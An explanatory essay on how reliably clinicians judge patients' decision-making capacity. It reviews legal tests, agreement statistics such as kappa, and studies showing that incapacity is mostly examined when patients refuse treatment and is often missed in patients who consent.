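# How reliable judgments of decision-making capacity are, and why they are mostly made when someone refuses

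## What decision-making capacity is and how clinicians judge it

Decision-making capacity, or capacity for short, is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A patient's consent to treatment, or refusal of it, is valid only if she has capacity. A clinician usually judges whether she does, and often it is the same clinician who proposed the treatment.

Suppose a surgeon tells a 78-year-old woman that she needs an operation to restore the blood supply to her leg. She nods, says the doctor knows best and signs the consent form. Nobody asks her what the operation is for. Two days later she says she doesn't want it. The surgeon wonders whether she is confused, and the ward calls a psychiatrist. If she is confused now, she may well have been confused when she signed the form, but her signature was enough to book the operating theatre.

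Baruth and Lapid (2017), in *Influence of Psychiatric Symptoms on Decisional Capacity in Treatment Refusal*, comment on a similar teaching case. Catherine, who is 55 and has breast cancer, mentions at her first consultation that for two years she has often been too tired to get out of bed, and that nobody would really miss her. Her oncologist treats her, and in the case as written nobody raises the question of her capacity. Then the tumour grows slightly, he suggests more aggressive treatment, and she refuses. He consults her family doctor, refers her to a psychiatrist and wonders whether grief has compromised her ability to decide. Most of what worries him was already present when she accepted treatment. A teaching case can't show how often this happens.

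### Consent and the four abilities

Appelbaum (2007), *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, lists three requirements for informed consent: the doctor discloses the relevant information, the patient is competent, and her choice is voluntary. Some writers use "competence" for what courts decide and "capacity" for what clinicians decide, but Appelbaum uses the two interchangeably because neither lawyers nor doctors stick to the distinction. If the patient lacks capacity, her consent is invalid, someone else has to decide for her, and a doctor who relies on her consent may face a claim for treating her without consent.

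None of that depends on whether she consented or refused. Either answer is invalid if she lacks capacity, but in practice a refusal stops the operation and everyone notices, while consent lets it go ahead.

Legal standards in the United States vary by jurisdiction, but most can be reduced to four abilities, which Appelbaum and Grisso listed together in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988).

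Understanding means grasping what the doctor has said about the illness, the treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Clinicians usually check this by asking the patient to explain it in her own words.

Appreciation is a patient's ability to recognize that the information applies to them. A man lacks it if he can explain correctly that untreated gangrene kills people but insists that his own black foot is only dirty. Appelbaum names delusions and extreme denial as the most common causes of a lack of appreciation.

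Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and give reasons for choosing one. Clinicians assess how the patient reaches the decision rather than the decision itself, because patients have a right to make choices that other people find unreasonable.

Expressing a choice is the least demanding of the four. The patient has to indicate what she wants, in speech or otherwise. Frequent reversals caused by a psychiatric or neurological illness may be a sign of incapacity, but a single change of mind, like the one in the surgical case, is not such a sign.

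Catherine tells her oncologist that she understands what is at stake and has made up her mind. Baruth and Lapid think that her understanding and her ability to state a choice may be easy to establish. Her reasoning and appreciation are harder to judge, because an assessor has to work out whether her decision comes from her own values or from depression.

Patients have these abilities to varying degrees, but the judgment of capacity is yes or no, so someone has to set a threshold. Appelbaum says it should reflect society's balance between respecting patients' choices and protecting them from bad ones, and that only people at the very bottom of the range of ability should be judged incompetent. He also observes that assessors in practice require more ability when more is at stake. Ethicists dispute whether this should mean a higher threshold for refusing treatment than for accepting it. Two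 assessors can therefore agree about a patient's abilities and still disagree about whether the patient has capacity.

### The test in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the test is set out in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A person lacks capacity for a decision if he cannot make it at the time in question because of an impairment or disturbance, even a temporary one, in how his mind or brain works. Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his decision. Failing on any one of these is enough. He only needs to retain the information for a short while, and he counts as understanding it if he can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding at all.

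The English test overlaps a good deal with the American list of four abilities. It does not list appreciation separately, and English assessors tend to consider it as part of understanding or of using and weighing. The bigger difference is that the English test requires an impairment to cause the inability, a condition absent from the American list. In England, a man who weighs his options badly only because he is stubborn has capacity, since stubbornness is not a disturbance of the mind or brain.

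In June 2026 the Supreme Court set out a new approach to deciding when a person is deprived of liberty. The Care Quality Commission told care providers that the ruling's definition of "valid consent" does not apply to consent to care and treatment, and that the requirements of the 2005 Act still stand (*CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty*, 2026).

In both the American and the English approach, capacity applies to one decision at one time. Someone who can decide about a blood test may be unable to decide about moving into a care home. Fever, low oxygen or sedation can take capacity away for a day, so Appelbaum advises clinicians to look for treatable causes and, if there is time, to assess twice before concluding that a patient lacks it. There is therefore nothing wrong in principle with assessing the woman on Wednesday. Nobody had properly assessed her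 on Monday, and even if someone had, that would not have settled whether she could refuse two days later.

Under the presumption of capacity in the first section of the Act, others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it. They must also take all practicable steps to help him decide before treating him as unable to, and they may not treat him as unable merely because his decision is unwise.

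The word "merely" in the rule allows doctors to treat an odd or dangerous choice as a reason to look more closely, but not as enough to conclude that the person lacks capacity. A wise decision, or one the doctor likes, is likewise not enough to show that the person has capacity. This follows just as surely from the test, but the section doesn't mention it.

In *TDB v London Borough of Haringey* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered how far the presumption of capacity excuses people from checking whether someone has it. T is a 25-year-old man with autism and severe anxiety. According to Mondaq's *Importance Of Capacity Assessments In Care Act Needs Assessments*, the council's assessment of his care needs recorded that he lacked capacity to understand sexual relationships. The council relied on what the agency running his placement said and did not assess his capacity itself. It argued that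 it didn't need to, because the law presumed T had capacity. The first judge accepted this argument, but the Court of Appeal rejected it and quashed the needs assessment.

*Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) reports a ruling by Lord Justice Baker on councils' assessments of care needs. Whenever there is reason to doubt the capacity of the person being assessed, an appropriately qualified professional must assess that capacity before the council finishes. The ruling is about social care, but the commentary describes it as equally relevant to other professionals. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as a reason to doubt, and a doctor will notice a refusal more easily than confusion in a patient who nods in agreement.

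### What an assessment consists of

According to Appelbaum, doctors judge capacity in every encounter with a patient, usually implicitly. The doctor talks to the patient, notices nothing wrong, and continues to presume that the patient has capacity.

Doctors who assess capacity explicitly usually use an unstructured interview. They ask about the illness, the proposed treatment and the patient's reasons, then form an overall impression, so two doctors may ask quite different things. Appelbaum reports that physicians may not know which standard to apply, may leave out the relevant criteria, and sometimes treat a diagnosis such as dementia as proof of incapacity.

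Records from London suggest that clinicians can judge capacity loosely. Brown, Tulloch and colleagues (2013), in *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, found 1,732 capacity assessments in the notes of one mental health trust between 2006 and 2010. Only 254 (14.7%) reported the statutory criteria. Most reported no criteria or arbitrary ones, and eight used a form designed for the purpose. Clinicians may have asked more than they wrote down. The Mental Capacity Act also came into force partway through the period, but the share reporting the criteria rose only from 11.5% before it to 15.5% after, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

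Family or friends can assess capacity for everyday decisions, but a health professional may need to assess it for consent to medical treatment, according to the charity Mind's guide to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Appelbaum thinks that any doctor who knows the criteria should be able to do the assessment, and that the treating doctor has the advantage of knowing both the patient and the treatment. Psychiatrists help with difficult cases. Questions about competence make up 3% to 25% of the requests that hospital psychiatrists receive, depending on the study. In the London records, doctors carried out 70.7% of the assessments, social workers and other approved mental health practitioners 17.8%, and nurses 6.0%.

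The best-known structured alternative is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. The clinician first explains the patient's condition, the recommended treatment and the other options, then asks set questions to test each of the four abilities and scores the answers. This takes an experienced interviewer about 20 minutes. The MacCAT-T has no pass mark, so the clinician has to combine the four separate scores with everything else she knows about the patient to reach a verdict.

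In *The MacCAT-T*, Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997) tested the interview of that name on 40 recently admitted patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 40 matched people in the community without mental illness. The patients did significantly worse on understanding and reasoning, although many did as well as the comparison group. Three raters scored the interviews for half of each group. A summary in *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* gives their agreement as intraclass correlations, which measure agreement on numerical scores, with 1 being perfect: 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation.

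Those figures are very high, but one of the three raters had helped write the instrument. (Appelbaum declares fees from sales of its manual.) More importantly, the figures measure agreement on scores. The instrument has no pass mark, so raters can give a patient identical scores and still disagree about whether she may decide for herself.

### Measuring the judgments

Raw agreement flatters assessors. Two doctors who call nearly everybody capable will agree on most patients without having listened to any of them. Kappa corrects for this:

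$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of patients on whom the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on whom they would agree by chance, given how often each finds incapacity. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Suppose two doctors assess the same 100 patients, each finds that 10 lack capacity, and they agree on 90. Chance alone would give agreement of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.08/0.18$, or about 0.44. If each had found incapacity in half the patients, chance agreement would be 0.5 and the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.8. So a kappa from a ward where incapacity is rare can't be compared directly with one from a dementia clinic. Appelbaum cites a kappa of 0.14 for physicians judging without set criteria, and 0.46 after researchers gave them specific legal standards.

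Other measures assess whether judgments are correct by comparing them with a reference standard, the assessment a study treats as the right answer, such as an expert's verdict after a MacCAT-T interview. Sensitivity is the share of people lacking capacity whom clinicians correctly identify. If 20 of 100 patients lack capacity by the reference standard and ward staff identify 5 of them, sensitivity is 25%. Specificity is the share of people with capacity whom clinicians correctly judge to have it. If the staff are right about 78 of the other 80, specificity is 97.5%. Overall, the staff are right about 83 of the 100 patients, even though they miss three-quarters of those who lack capacity.

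Raising a test's sensitivity usually lowers its specificity. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, is scored from 0 to 30. Scores under 19 make incapacity very likely, and scores above a threshold somewhere between 23 and 26 suggest capacity, but Appelbaum reports that no single cutoff gives both high sensitivity and high specificity.

Appelbaum concedes that there is no clear standard for checking clinicians' judgments of capacity, and that different instruments identify different patients as impaired. A sensitivity of 25% therefore means that clinicians recognized a quarter of the patients classified as impaired by the assessment the researchers chose.

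Three questions about capacity judgments are easily confused: whether assessors agree, whether they are right, and whom they assess. Agreement doesn't establish correctness. Two doctors who both treat a diagnosis of dementia as proof of incapacity will agree about every patient who has one, but they will be wrong about many of them. More than half of people with mild to moderate dementia may have impaired capacity, but many others can decide for themselves. Accurate assessments also don't help patients who are never assessed. A psychiatrist who made no mistakes but saw only people who had refused treatment would find every refuser who lacked capacity and miss everyone who lacked capacity but accepted treatment. Assessing people's capacity mainly when they refuse or disagree, and rarely when they agree, is called selective questioning. A hospital that calculates its sensitivity from referred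 patients alone will not detect this pattern, because the calculation leaves out patients who accepted treatment and were never referred.

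## Studies in which several clinicians judge the same patient

To find out how much clinicians agree about capacity, researchers ask several of them to judge the same patients. Usually the researchers record one interview and give every clinician the recording, because few patients would be willing to answer the same questions several times. Each clinician then says whether the patient has capacity, without knowing what the others said. Agreement ranges from barely better than chance to almost perfect.

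### Low agreement about Alzheimer's disease

*Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson, 1997) had five physicians watch films of 45 people answering a standardized interview about consent to treatment. Sixteen were healthy older people and 29 had mild Alzheimer's disease. The physicians worked in geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine or neurology at a university medical centre. All had experience of assessing people with dementia, and none knew which of the people filmed had a diagnosis.

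The physicians agreed on 98% of the healthy people and 56% of the patients, only slightly more than the half that two people tossing coins would agree on. Kappa for the patients was 0.14 (the figure Appelbaum cites for physicians judging without set criteria), and Marson could not distinguish it statistically from zero. Marson reports a kappa of 1.00 for the healthy group, but that requires perfect agreement, not 98%, so the two figures may come from different calculations.

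Seven of the ten possible pairs among the five physicians differed significantly in their judgments of the 29 patients. Careless mistakes would tend to even out over that many patients, so differences this consistent suggest that some of the physicians were stricter than others. Marson concluded that a physician's judgment can't serve as the gold standard for capacity in dementia.

In a much larger study in 2011, five experienced consultation psychiatrists judged capacity from 555 filmed interviews with 188 people who had Alzheimer's disease. Consultation psychiatrists are the specialists other hospital doctors call in for questions like this. The interviews covered three decisions: appointing someone to decide about research on the person's behalf, joining a hypothetical trial of a new drug, and joining a hypothetical trial of brain surgery. Group kappa was between 0.40 and 0.45 for the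 three decisions, clearly better than Marson's figure but still mediocre. For individual pairs of psychiatrists, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.64, so a patient's chance of getting the same answer twice would depend a great deal on which two psychiatrists she saw.

The researchers looked for the sources of this variation and found that some psychiatrists were stricter than others, as in Marson's study. The psychiatrists were also only moderately consistent when they judged the same material again, which limits how closely they can agree with each other. The researchers added that judging capacity to take part in research was fairly new to the psychiatrists, and that their own method of collecting the judgments had limitations. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the experiment rather than from psychiatric practice.

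### High agreement on hospital wards

Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London found far better agreement about psychiatric inpatients than there was about people with mild dementia. Between October 2003 and February 2004, they approached patients newly admitted to three acute wards. Two research interviewers each saw the same 55 patients, one to seven days apart. Each used the MacCAT-T and an ordinary clinical interview to judge whether the patient had capacity to decide about treatment. One judged that 24 patients lacked capacity, and the other judged that 25 did. They agreed on 91% of the patients, with a kappa of 0.82.

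This was a harder test than showing two people the same film, because two interviewers may draw different answers from the same patient, and a newly admitted patient may improve within a week. The researchers therefore expected the design to lower kappa, if anything. But the interviewers prepared by reading the case notes and talking to the ward team, so they shared a picture of the patient before the interviews began. Of the 127 patients the researchers approached, 39 refused to take part and ten were too disturbed or unable to agree to it. The researchers found no significant difference in diagnosis or legal status between these patients and the participants, and thought leaving them out was unlikely to matter. That may be right, although people who refuse a research interview may include some whose refusal of treatment would be difficult to judge.

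The interviewers agreed better on the verdicts than on the scores behind them. On the MacCAT-T scales, weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.71 for appreciation, 0.65 for understanding, 0.54 for reasoning and 0.33 for expressing a choice. The Maudsley researchers attribute the better agreement on verdicts to the clinical interview, which let both interviewers take the patient's wider situation into account. The MacCAT-T's designers obtained high agreement, but their raters scored the same interviews, so the result did not reflect differences between one interview and the next.

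Three consultant psychiatrists and a consultant psychologist then read transcripts of the MacCAT-T interviews. They applied the definition of inability to decide that later went into the Mental Capacity Act, and their only training was a brief discussion of it. For the first set of 55 transcripts, they had no other information. Mean kappa among the readers and the interviewer was 0.60, and the lowest for any pair was 0.32. With the second set, the readers also received summaries of about 200 words giving the reason for admission, the patient's psychiatric history and any risk of harm. Mean kappa rose to 0.84, with no pair below 0.71. The readers had by then practised on 55 transcripts, which may explain part of the rise.

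*The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments* (Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues, 2007) used a similar method with 40 acute medical inpatients at a teaching hospital. Each patient had a clinical interview, the MacCAT-T and a second structured interview called Thinking Rationally About Treatment. Expert raters read the transcripts, and the mean kappa for their agreement was 0.76.

Figures like these are typical of psychiatry. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2018), a review first printed in 2007, found five studies in which two or more raters used the same structured or semi-structured interview to reach a yes-or-no verdict. The kappas were 0.74, 0.75, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.87. The reviewers concluded that clinicians can assess capacity reliably, but they left out studies devoted to dementia, whose results would have challenged this conclusion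 most.

### How the mix of patients changes kappa

Some of the spread comes from how agreement is calculated. Suppose two doctors judge the same 100 patients on each of two wards, and agree about 85 of them on each ward. Incapacity is common on one ward and rare on the other.

| | Incapacity common | Incapacity rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors find incapacity | 40 | 5 |
| Both doctors find capacity | 45 | 80 |
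| Only doctor A finds incapacity | 8 | 8 |
| Only doctor B finds incapacity | 7 | 7 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.31 |

On the first ward doctor A finds incapacity in 48 patients and doctor B in 47. Chance agreement is $0.48 \times 0.47 + 0.52 \times 0.53 = 0.501$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.501}{1 - 0.501} \approx 0.70$$

On the second ward, one doctor finds incapacity in 13 patients and the other in 12. Chance agreement is 0.781, and kappa drops to 0.31, even though the doctors disagree about as many patients as on the first ward.

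Almost half of the Maudsley patients lacked capacity, which is close to the proportion that gives the highest kappa for a given rate of agreement. If the interviewers had agreed just as often on a ward where each of them found incapacity in 10% of patients, their kappa would have been about 0.50, too low to count as the near-perfect agreement that the Maudsley researchers reported.

An article in The Jury Expert gives a real example from a different kind of competence, defendants' competence to stand trial. Most cases had three evaluators. At the first evaluation, all the evaluators agreed in 71% of cases, finding the defendant competent in 59% and incompetent in 12%. If every case had exactly three evaluators, then in the other 29% two evaluators disagreed with the third, so only one of the three possible pairs agreed. Average agreement between pairs is then $0.71 + 0.29/3$, or about 81%,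 and kappa is between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on which way the split cases went. So evaluators can agree about four times in five and still have a kappa close to the one for the psychiatrists judging people with Alzheimer's disease.

This arithmetic can't account for Marson's result, because the raw agreement was only 56%. A better explanation is that the patients were borderline. Raymont and colleagues divided their 40 patients into those every rater thought capable, those every rater thought incapable, and those the raters disagreed about. The first group had better cognition than the second, was more likely to live independently and did better on every part of both structured interviews. The third group came in between, so the raters mostly disagreed about patients who really were borderline. A general ward has plenty of patients who are either alert or very confused. Many people with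 mild Alzheimer's disease are borderline, and a study that recruits only people with mild Alzheimer's will find low agreement even if its physicians are as good as anyone's.

### Differences between interviews

The lowest kappas come from studies in which raters watched a filmed interview, even though filming removes a source of disagreement that exists in ordinary practice by letting every rater hear the same questions and answers. The Maudsley interviewers, who questioned their patients separately, reached 0.82. The type of patient seems to affect agreement more than whether raters interview separately.

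Structured questions don't explain the pattern either, because Marson's physicians all watched a standardized interview and still disagreed about what the answers meant. A structured interview fixes the questions, but each rater still has to decide how good the answers must be.

Judges can agree fairly well about the capacity of people with Alzheimer's disease. In one clinical trial, researchers interviewed participants with mild to moderate disease using the MacCAT-CR, the version of the MacArthur tool for research consent. Judges who did not know the participants' clinical status agreed, with a kappa of 0.73, about who could give their own consent. This does not contradict Marson's result, because the trial covered a wider range of severity and people who enrol in trials are a selected group. But it makes Marson's 0.14 hard to quote as the general reliability of capacity judgments in dementia.

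Assessors may also be judging capacity for different decisions. In *Variable Judgments of Decisional Capacity in Cognitively Impaired Research Subjects*, research assistants asked 149 people with dementia about joining five hypothetical research projects with different risks and benefits. After each answer, the assistant used Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities to judge whether the person was competent to make that decision. Carers separately gave their own views, based on living with or knowing the person. For most patients, both the assistants' and the carers' verdicts changed with the project. The level of agreement between assistants and carers also varied by project. Two doctors can therefore reach opposite verdicts about the same patient because one has a blood test in mind and the other a major operation.

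### The same evidence and different thresholds

After the Maudsley raters had finished, they met to discuss the cases they had disagreed on. Most of the disagreements were about reasoning and appreciation. Some raters thought a patient could reason if she gave some sensible answers at some point in the interview and they were reasonably consistent with her final choice. Others treated anything beyond a trivial inconsistency as a failure. The raters also disagreed about patients whose insight came and went. The lenient raters took a glimpse of insight as a sign that the patient could, at some level, see that the information applied to her, while the strict raters took any significant fluctuation to mean that her capacity was impaired.

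The raters had read the same words and may have noticed the same inconsistencies, but they had no rule for how much inconsistency amounts to incapacity, and the statutory definition doesn't supply one. Even after discussing the cases and trying the idea that a riskier choice should make a finding of incapacity more likely, they could not agree on two of them.

Another research team, with more raters, showed each of 99 clinicians one of two filmed interviews about joining a trial, either of a medication or of brain surgery. Clinicians who had watched the same film still disagreed considerably, and none of the clinician characteristics that the researchers examined explained why.

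In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) used a written case instead of an interview. Physicians who treat eating disorders in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States read about a patient with anorexia who refuses treatment. They could answer that the patient had full capacity, had diminished capacity but could still decide, or had no capacity. Twelve of the 53 Japanese physicians (23%), 27 of the 85 British physicians (32%) and 30 of the 85 American physicians (35%) answered that the patient had no capacity. The difference between countries was not statistically significant, so most of the disagreement was among physicians in the same country.

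Kappa can't be calculated from a single case, but the rate of agreement can. Of the 223 physicians, 69 judged that the patient lacked capacity, so two picked at random would give the same yes-or-no answer about 57% of the time. This is nearly identical to the figure for Marson's physicians and their Alzheimer's patients. Missed facial expressions or bad follow-up questions can't explain the disagreement, because all the physicians in each country read the same text (the Japanese version was a separate translation).

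Takimoto also asked what the physicians considered important in assessing capacity, and used the British and American answers to compare those who found capacity with those who didn't. Seventy-seven per cent of the physicians who found no capacity stressed "psychopathological values", compared with 57% of the others. These values come from the illness and can change with recovery, such as a distorted view of body weight. Physicians who found capacity more often stressed the ability to express a choice (73% compared with 58%). Takimoto compared ten factors in this way, so the second difference in particular may be due to chance. The first fits an old difficulty with anorexia, which is that a patient may fully understand that starvation kills people and could kill her, and still care more about staying thin. Whether she has capacity then depends on whether that preference is considered her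 own or a symptom.

Physicians who reached the same verdict sometimes had different reasons. Of the 69 who found no capacity, 48 attributed this to the psychopathology of anorexia, and 13 thought that malnutrition had lowered the patient's level of consciousness. Food might restore consciousness within days but would probably do much less for the psychopathology. Physicians who thought the patient could decide also disagreed about whether to respect the refusal. Among them, 37 of 55 Americans would respect it, but only 7 of 41 Japanese would.

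Takimoto proposes adding psychopathological values to the assessment. That could well make physicians more consistent, but it would do so by moving the rest towards the view of those who found incapacity, and a survey of opinions can't show that this view is right.

Even with a structured instrument, someone has to decide which scores count as a pass. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* reports the results of applying two sets of pass marks to the same scores, from people assessed for their ability to consent to research. When the researchers based the pass marks on the scores of healthy people, 31 participants with Alzheimer's disease (84%) failed on at least one ability. When they based the pass marks on experts' judgments, 23 (62%) failed. For at least eight people, the result depended on how the researchers had chosen the cutoff.

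Clinical judgment and the MacCAT-T can also disagree. Takimoto cites a study of anorexia by Elzakkers and colleagues in which clinicians found diminished capacity in 29% of the patients who had full capacity according to the MacCAT-T. Of the patients whom clinicians judged to have diminished capacity, 48% had full capacity on the MacCAT-T. The clinicians may have noticed something about the patients' values that the instrument doesn't measure well. They may also have assumed that people with severe anorexia can't decide about food.

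### Legal standards, structured interviews and training

If physicians disagree because they use different standards, giving them the same standards should reduce the disagreement. Marson (2000), in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, tried this with five physicians from the same specialties as before. They watched films of 10 healthy older people and 21 people with Alzheimer's disease, each responding to two invented medical cases, one about a tumour and one about heart disease. For each film, the physicians judged the person's competency under each of five legal standards and then gave their own personal judgment.

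In 2000, average agreement in the personal judgments about the patients was 76% and kappa was 0.48 (Appelbaum gives 0.46), up from 56% and 0.14 in 1997. Marson credits this large improvement to the legal standards, but the patients also differed. In 1997 they all had mild disease, while in 2000 only 10 did. The other 11 had moderate disease, which usually makes incapacity easier to see.

It is possible to work out how much this could matter. Suppose the legal standards taught the physicians nothing. They agree about the 10 mild patients 56% of the time, exactly as in 1997, and they all find that the 11 moderate patients lack capacity. Overall agreement is then

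$$\frac{10 \times 0.56 + 11 \times 1}{21} \approx 0.79$$

which is slightly *more* than Marson observed. If the physicians also find incapacity in half of their judgments of the mild patients, kappa comes to about 0.42. Real physicians surely disagreed about a few of the moderate patients, so this is an extreme case, and the standards may well have helped. But the change in patients could account for most of the improvement. A cleaner experiment would show the same films to two groups of physicians and give the standards to only one group.

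Among the separate standards, raw agreement was highest, at 84%, on whether the patient could state a choice, and lowest, at 67%, on whether she appreciated its consequences. But Marson reports agreement beyond chance only for understanding the situation (kappa 0.57) and giving rational reasons (0.39). Stating a choice is not included, probably because almost every patient could do it, so physicians would have agreed most of the time by chance. Physicians' personal judgments followed understanding, reasoning and appreciation. Physicians who are free to choose their own test therefore do not simply accept a clear yes or no from the patient, at least when they know that someone has asked them to judge capacity.

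The evidence for structured interviews is better, although the most obvious comparison overstates their advantage. Okai and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.81 when raters used the same interview, and 0.45 in six studies that compared a clinician's own impression with a researcher's structured assessment. But most of the raters in the first group also judged the same recording, so the difference in agreement cannot be attributed to the interview alone. In all six studies, the clinicians found fewer patients lacking capacity than the researchers did.

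The Maudsley figures come closer to isolating the effect because they concern the same 55 patients. Agreement between the two interviewers, who worked separately, was 0.82. Their mean agreement with a member of the ward team, usually a nurse, was 0.51. But the interviewers differed from the ward staff in more than their use of the tool. They were psychiatrists, had just interviewed the patient about the treatment decision, and knew that a colleague would assess the same person. It seems reasonable to conclude that a structured interview together with a clinical one improves agreement, but these figures don't establish by how much.

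Structured assessments also vary widely. Okai and colleagues counted 29 assessment tools in 37 papers. *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research* describes some instruments that ask standard questions about a hypothetical study, and others that let researchers tailor the information and the acceptable answers to the real one. The instruments also differ in how much skill the interviewer needs. A tailored interview is more relevant to the patient's actual decision, but it lets two interviewers differ more in how they conduct it.

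In *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025) asked 21 experts what the MacArthur interviews should cover when a patient is considering one of the new antibody drugs for Alzheimer's disease. After two rounds of questions, the experts reached consensus on 85% of the proposed features of the treatment, 90% of the benefits and 88% of the risks. Interviewers who follow the resulting list should at least be testing patients on the same facts. The list will make little difference if clinicians don't use the interviews, and Karneboge and colleagues put the share of psychiatrists who use such tools at 4%. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, which compares early-stage patients with healthy people, also reports that there is no standard procedure, that the treating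 physician decides, and that physicians can differ widely over what counts as capacity.

The effect of training on agreement between clinicians is harder to evaluate because researchers often measure other outcomes. In *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, Cartwright, Indranoi and colleagues (2026) taught capacity assessment to doctors in three American residency programmes, with 83 eligible participants. Their main measures include the residents' own reports of their knowledge and confidence, but a course could make residents more confident without making them more likely to agree about the same patient.

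Two comparisons planned as part of *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of supported advance care planning for people with dementia, will measure agreement directly. In one, dementia care managers will judge whether people can consent to making an advance directive, and physicians or psychotherapists with expertise in capacity will judge recordings of the same conversations. In the other, nurses, physicians and psychotherapists will read a written case of mild dementia online, after seeing the criteria for capacity. Agreement was worst for mild dementia in 1997, so this is a reasonable case to test. Because everyone online will see the criteria first, the comparison won't measure how much the criteria help.

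### Agreement on a wrong answer

Disagreement between doctors can show the minimum number of mistakes they made. When two doctors watch the same film and only one judges that the patient has capacity, one of them is wrong. The two doctors in the table above therefore made at least 15 mistakes between them. This doesn't follow when the doctors interview the patient separately, since the patient can regain capacity in the days between interviews and both doctors can be right. Agreement on the other 85 patients doesn't show that the doctors were right, since both may have made the same mistake.

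The Maudsley researchers wrote that, for lack of a gold standard, their own study could not show whether the assessments were valid.

Some of the things that raise agreement could easily leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. The second set of transcripts came with 200-word summaries, which the researchers regard as the normal context for a clinical judgment. Knowing the patient's history may help a doctor recognize a delusion that looks like a plausible complaint in the transcript, and this would raise kappa. But kappa would also rise if a summary that listed several admissions and a risk of violence pushed all four readers towards finding incapacity, whatever the patient said in the interview.

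The interview can mislead all the raters in the same way. Some Maudsley patients found the amount of information in the MacCAT-T overwhelming, and the researchers suspected that for them it had become a test of memory. Earlier studies had found that an information sheet significantly improved some people's capacity. A patient who would have managed with a sheet may fail without one, and every rater who reads the transcript will draw the same conclusion from her poor answers.

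At their meeting, the Maudsley raters also concluded that they had probably been biased towards finding capacity in patients who made the apparently correct decision, which was to agree to treatment. A bias that all the raters share doesn't lower kappa. If a patient accepted her medication without understanding what it was for, and every rater gave her the benefit of the doubt because she had agreed, her case would count as perfect agreement.

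## Surveys of whole wards and the incapacity that staff miss

Surveying a whole ward may show whether raters are all too lenient with patients who agree to treatment, which comparing the raters with one another can't do. Researchers assess everyone admitted over some period, whatever each patient has said about treatment, and separately ask staff which patients lack capacity. The researchers' count then includes patients whose incapacity nobody had suspected.

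### General medical wards

For a survey of this kind published in 2004, researchers in London recruited 302 consecutive patients with acute medical illnesses over 18 months. They counted 72 as lacking capacity without an interview because these patients were unconscious, severely cognitively impaired or unable to express a choice. Another 71 refused to take part or could not speak English. The researchers assessed the remaining 159 with the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and judged that 31% of them lacked capacity (95% confidence interval 24% to 38%).

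They estimated that at least 40% of the whole sample lacked capacity. This figure combines the 72 plainly incapable patients with the 50 found to lack capacity at interview, for a total of 122 out of 302. It is a minimum because it counts all 71 patients they did not interview as capable. If those 71 lacked capacity as often as the patients who were interviewed, the true figure would be about 48%.

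The clinical teams recognised 12 of the 50, a sensitivity of 24%. This excludes the 72 plainly incapable patients. If the teams recognised all of those, as they almost certainly did, they identified 84 of 122, or 69%. The 24% figure is more useful here because it covers people who can hold a conversation and might be given a consent form. Older patients and those with cognitive impairment were more likely to lack capacity, and the researchers suggested screening for cognitive impairment to find the doubtful cases.

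*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar survey of an internal medicine ward in Lausanne in the summer of 2007. Of the 195 patients assessed within 72 hours of admission, 38 plainly lacked capacity. A senior psychiatrist assessed the other 157 using Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities and judged that 14 of them also lacked capacity, bringing the total to 52 (26.7%). The ward staff gave yes-or-no opinions without knowing hers.

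Residents, the more junior doctors, recognised 5 of the 14 incapable patients (35.7%), nurses 7 (50%) and chief residents 8 (57.1%). The patients' own general practitioners did about as badly as the residents, and many were puzzled by the question. Specificity was around 95% for all of them, so the staff seldom doubted a patient who had capacity. The sensitivities are very rough because they are based on only 14 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the residents runs from about 16% to 61%.

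Fassassi and colleagues report that the majority view of resident, nurse and chief resident had the highest sensitivity, at 78.6%, or 11 of the 14 incapable patients. Their main conclusion, that a team judges capacity better than any of its members, rests on this result. But a majority could not have identified 11 patients. The three groups recognised 5, 7 and 8 incapable patients, which is 20 correct votes in all, and a majority needs two votes for each patient, so it could have identified ten at most. Either the researchers combined the opinions in some other way or there is a mistake in the figures.

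The three team members disagreed about 22 patients, and the psychiatrist found that 11 of those patients lacked capacity. Of the 135 patients the team agreed about, only 3 lacked capacity. Disagreement among colleagues was therefore a good reason to call a psychiatrist, and it can arise whether or not the patient refuses anything.

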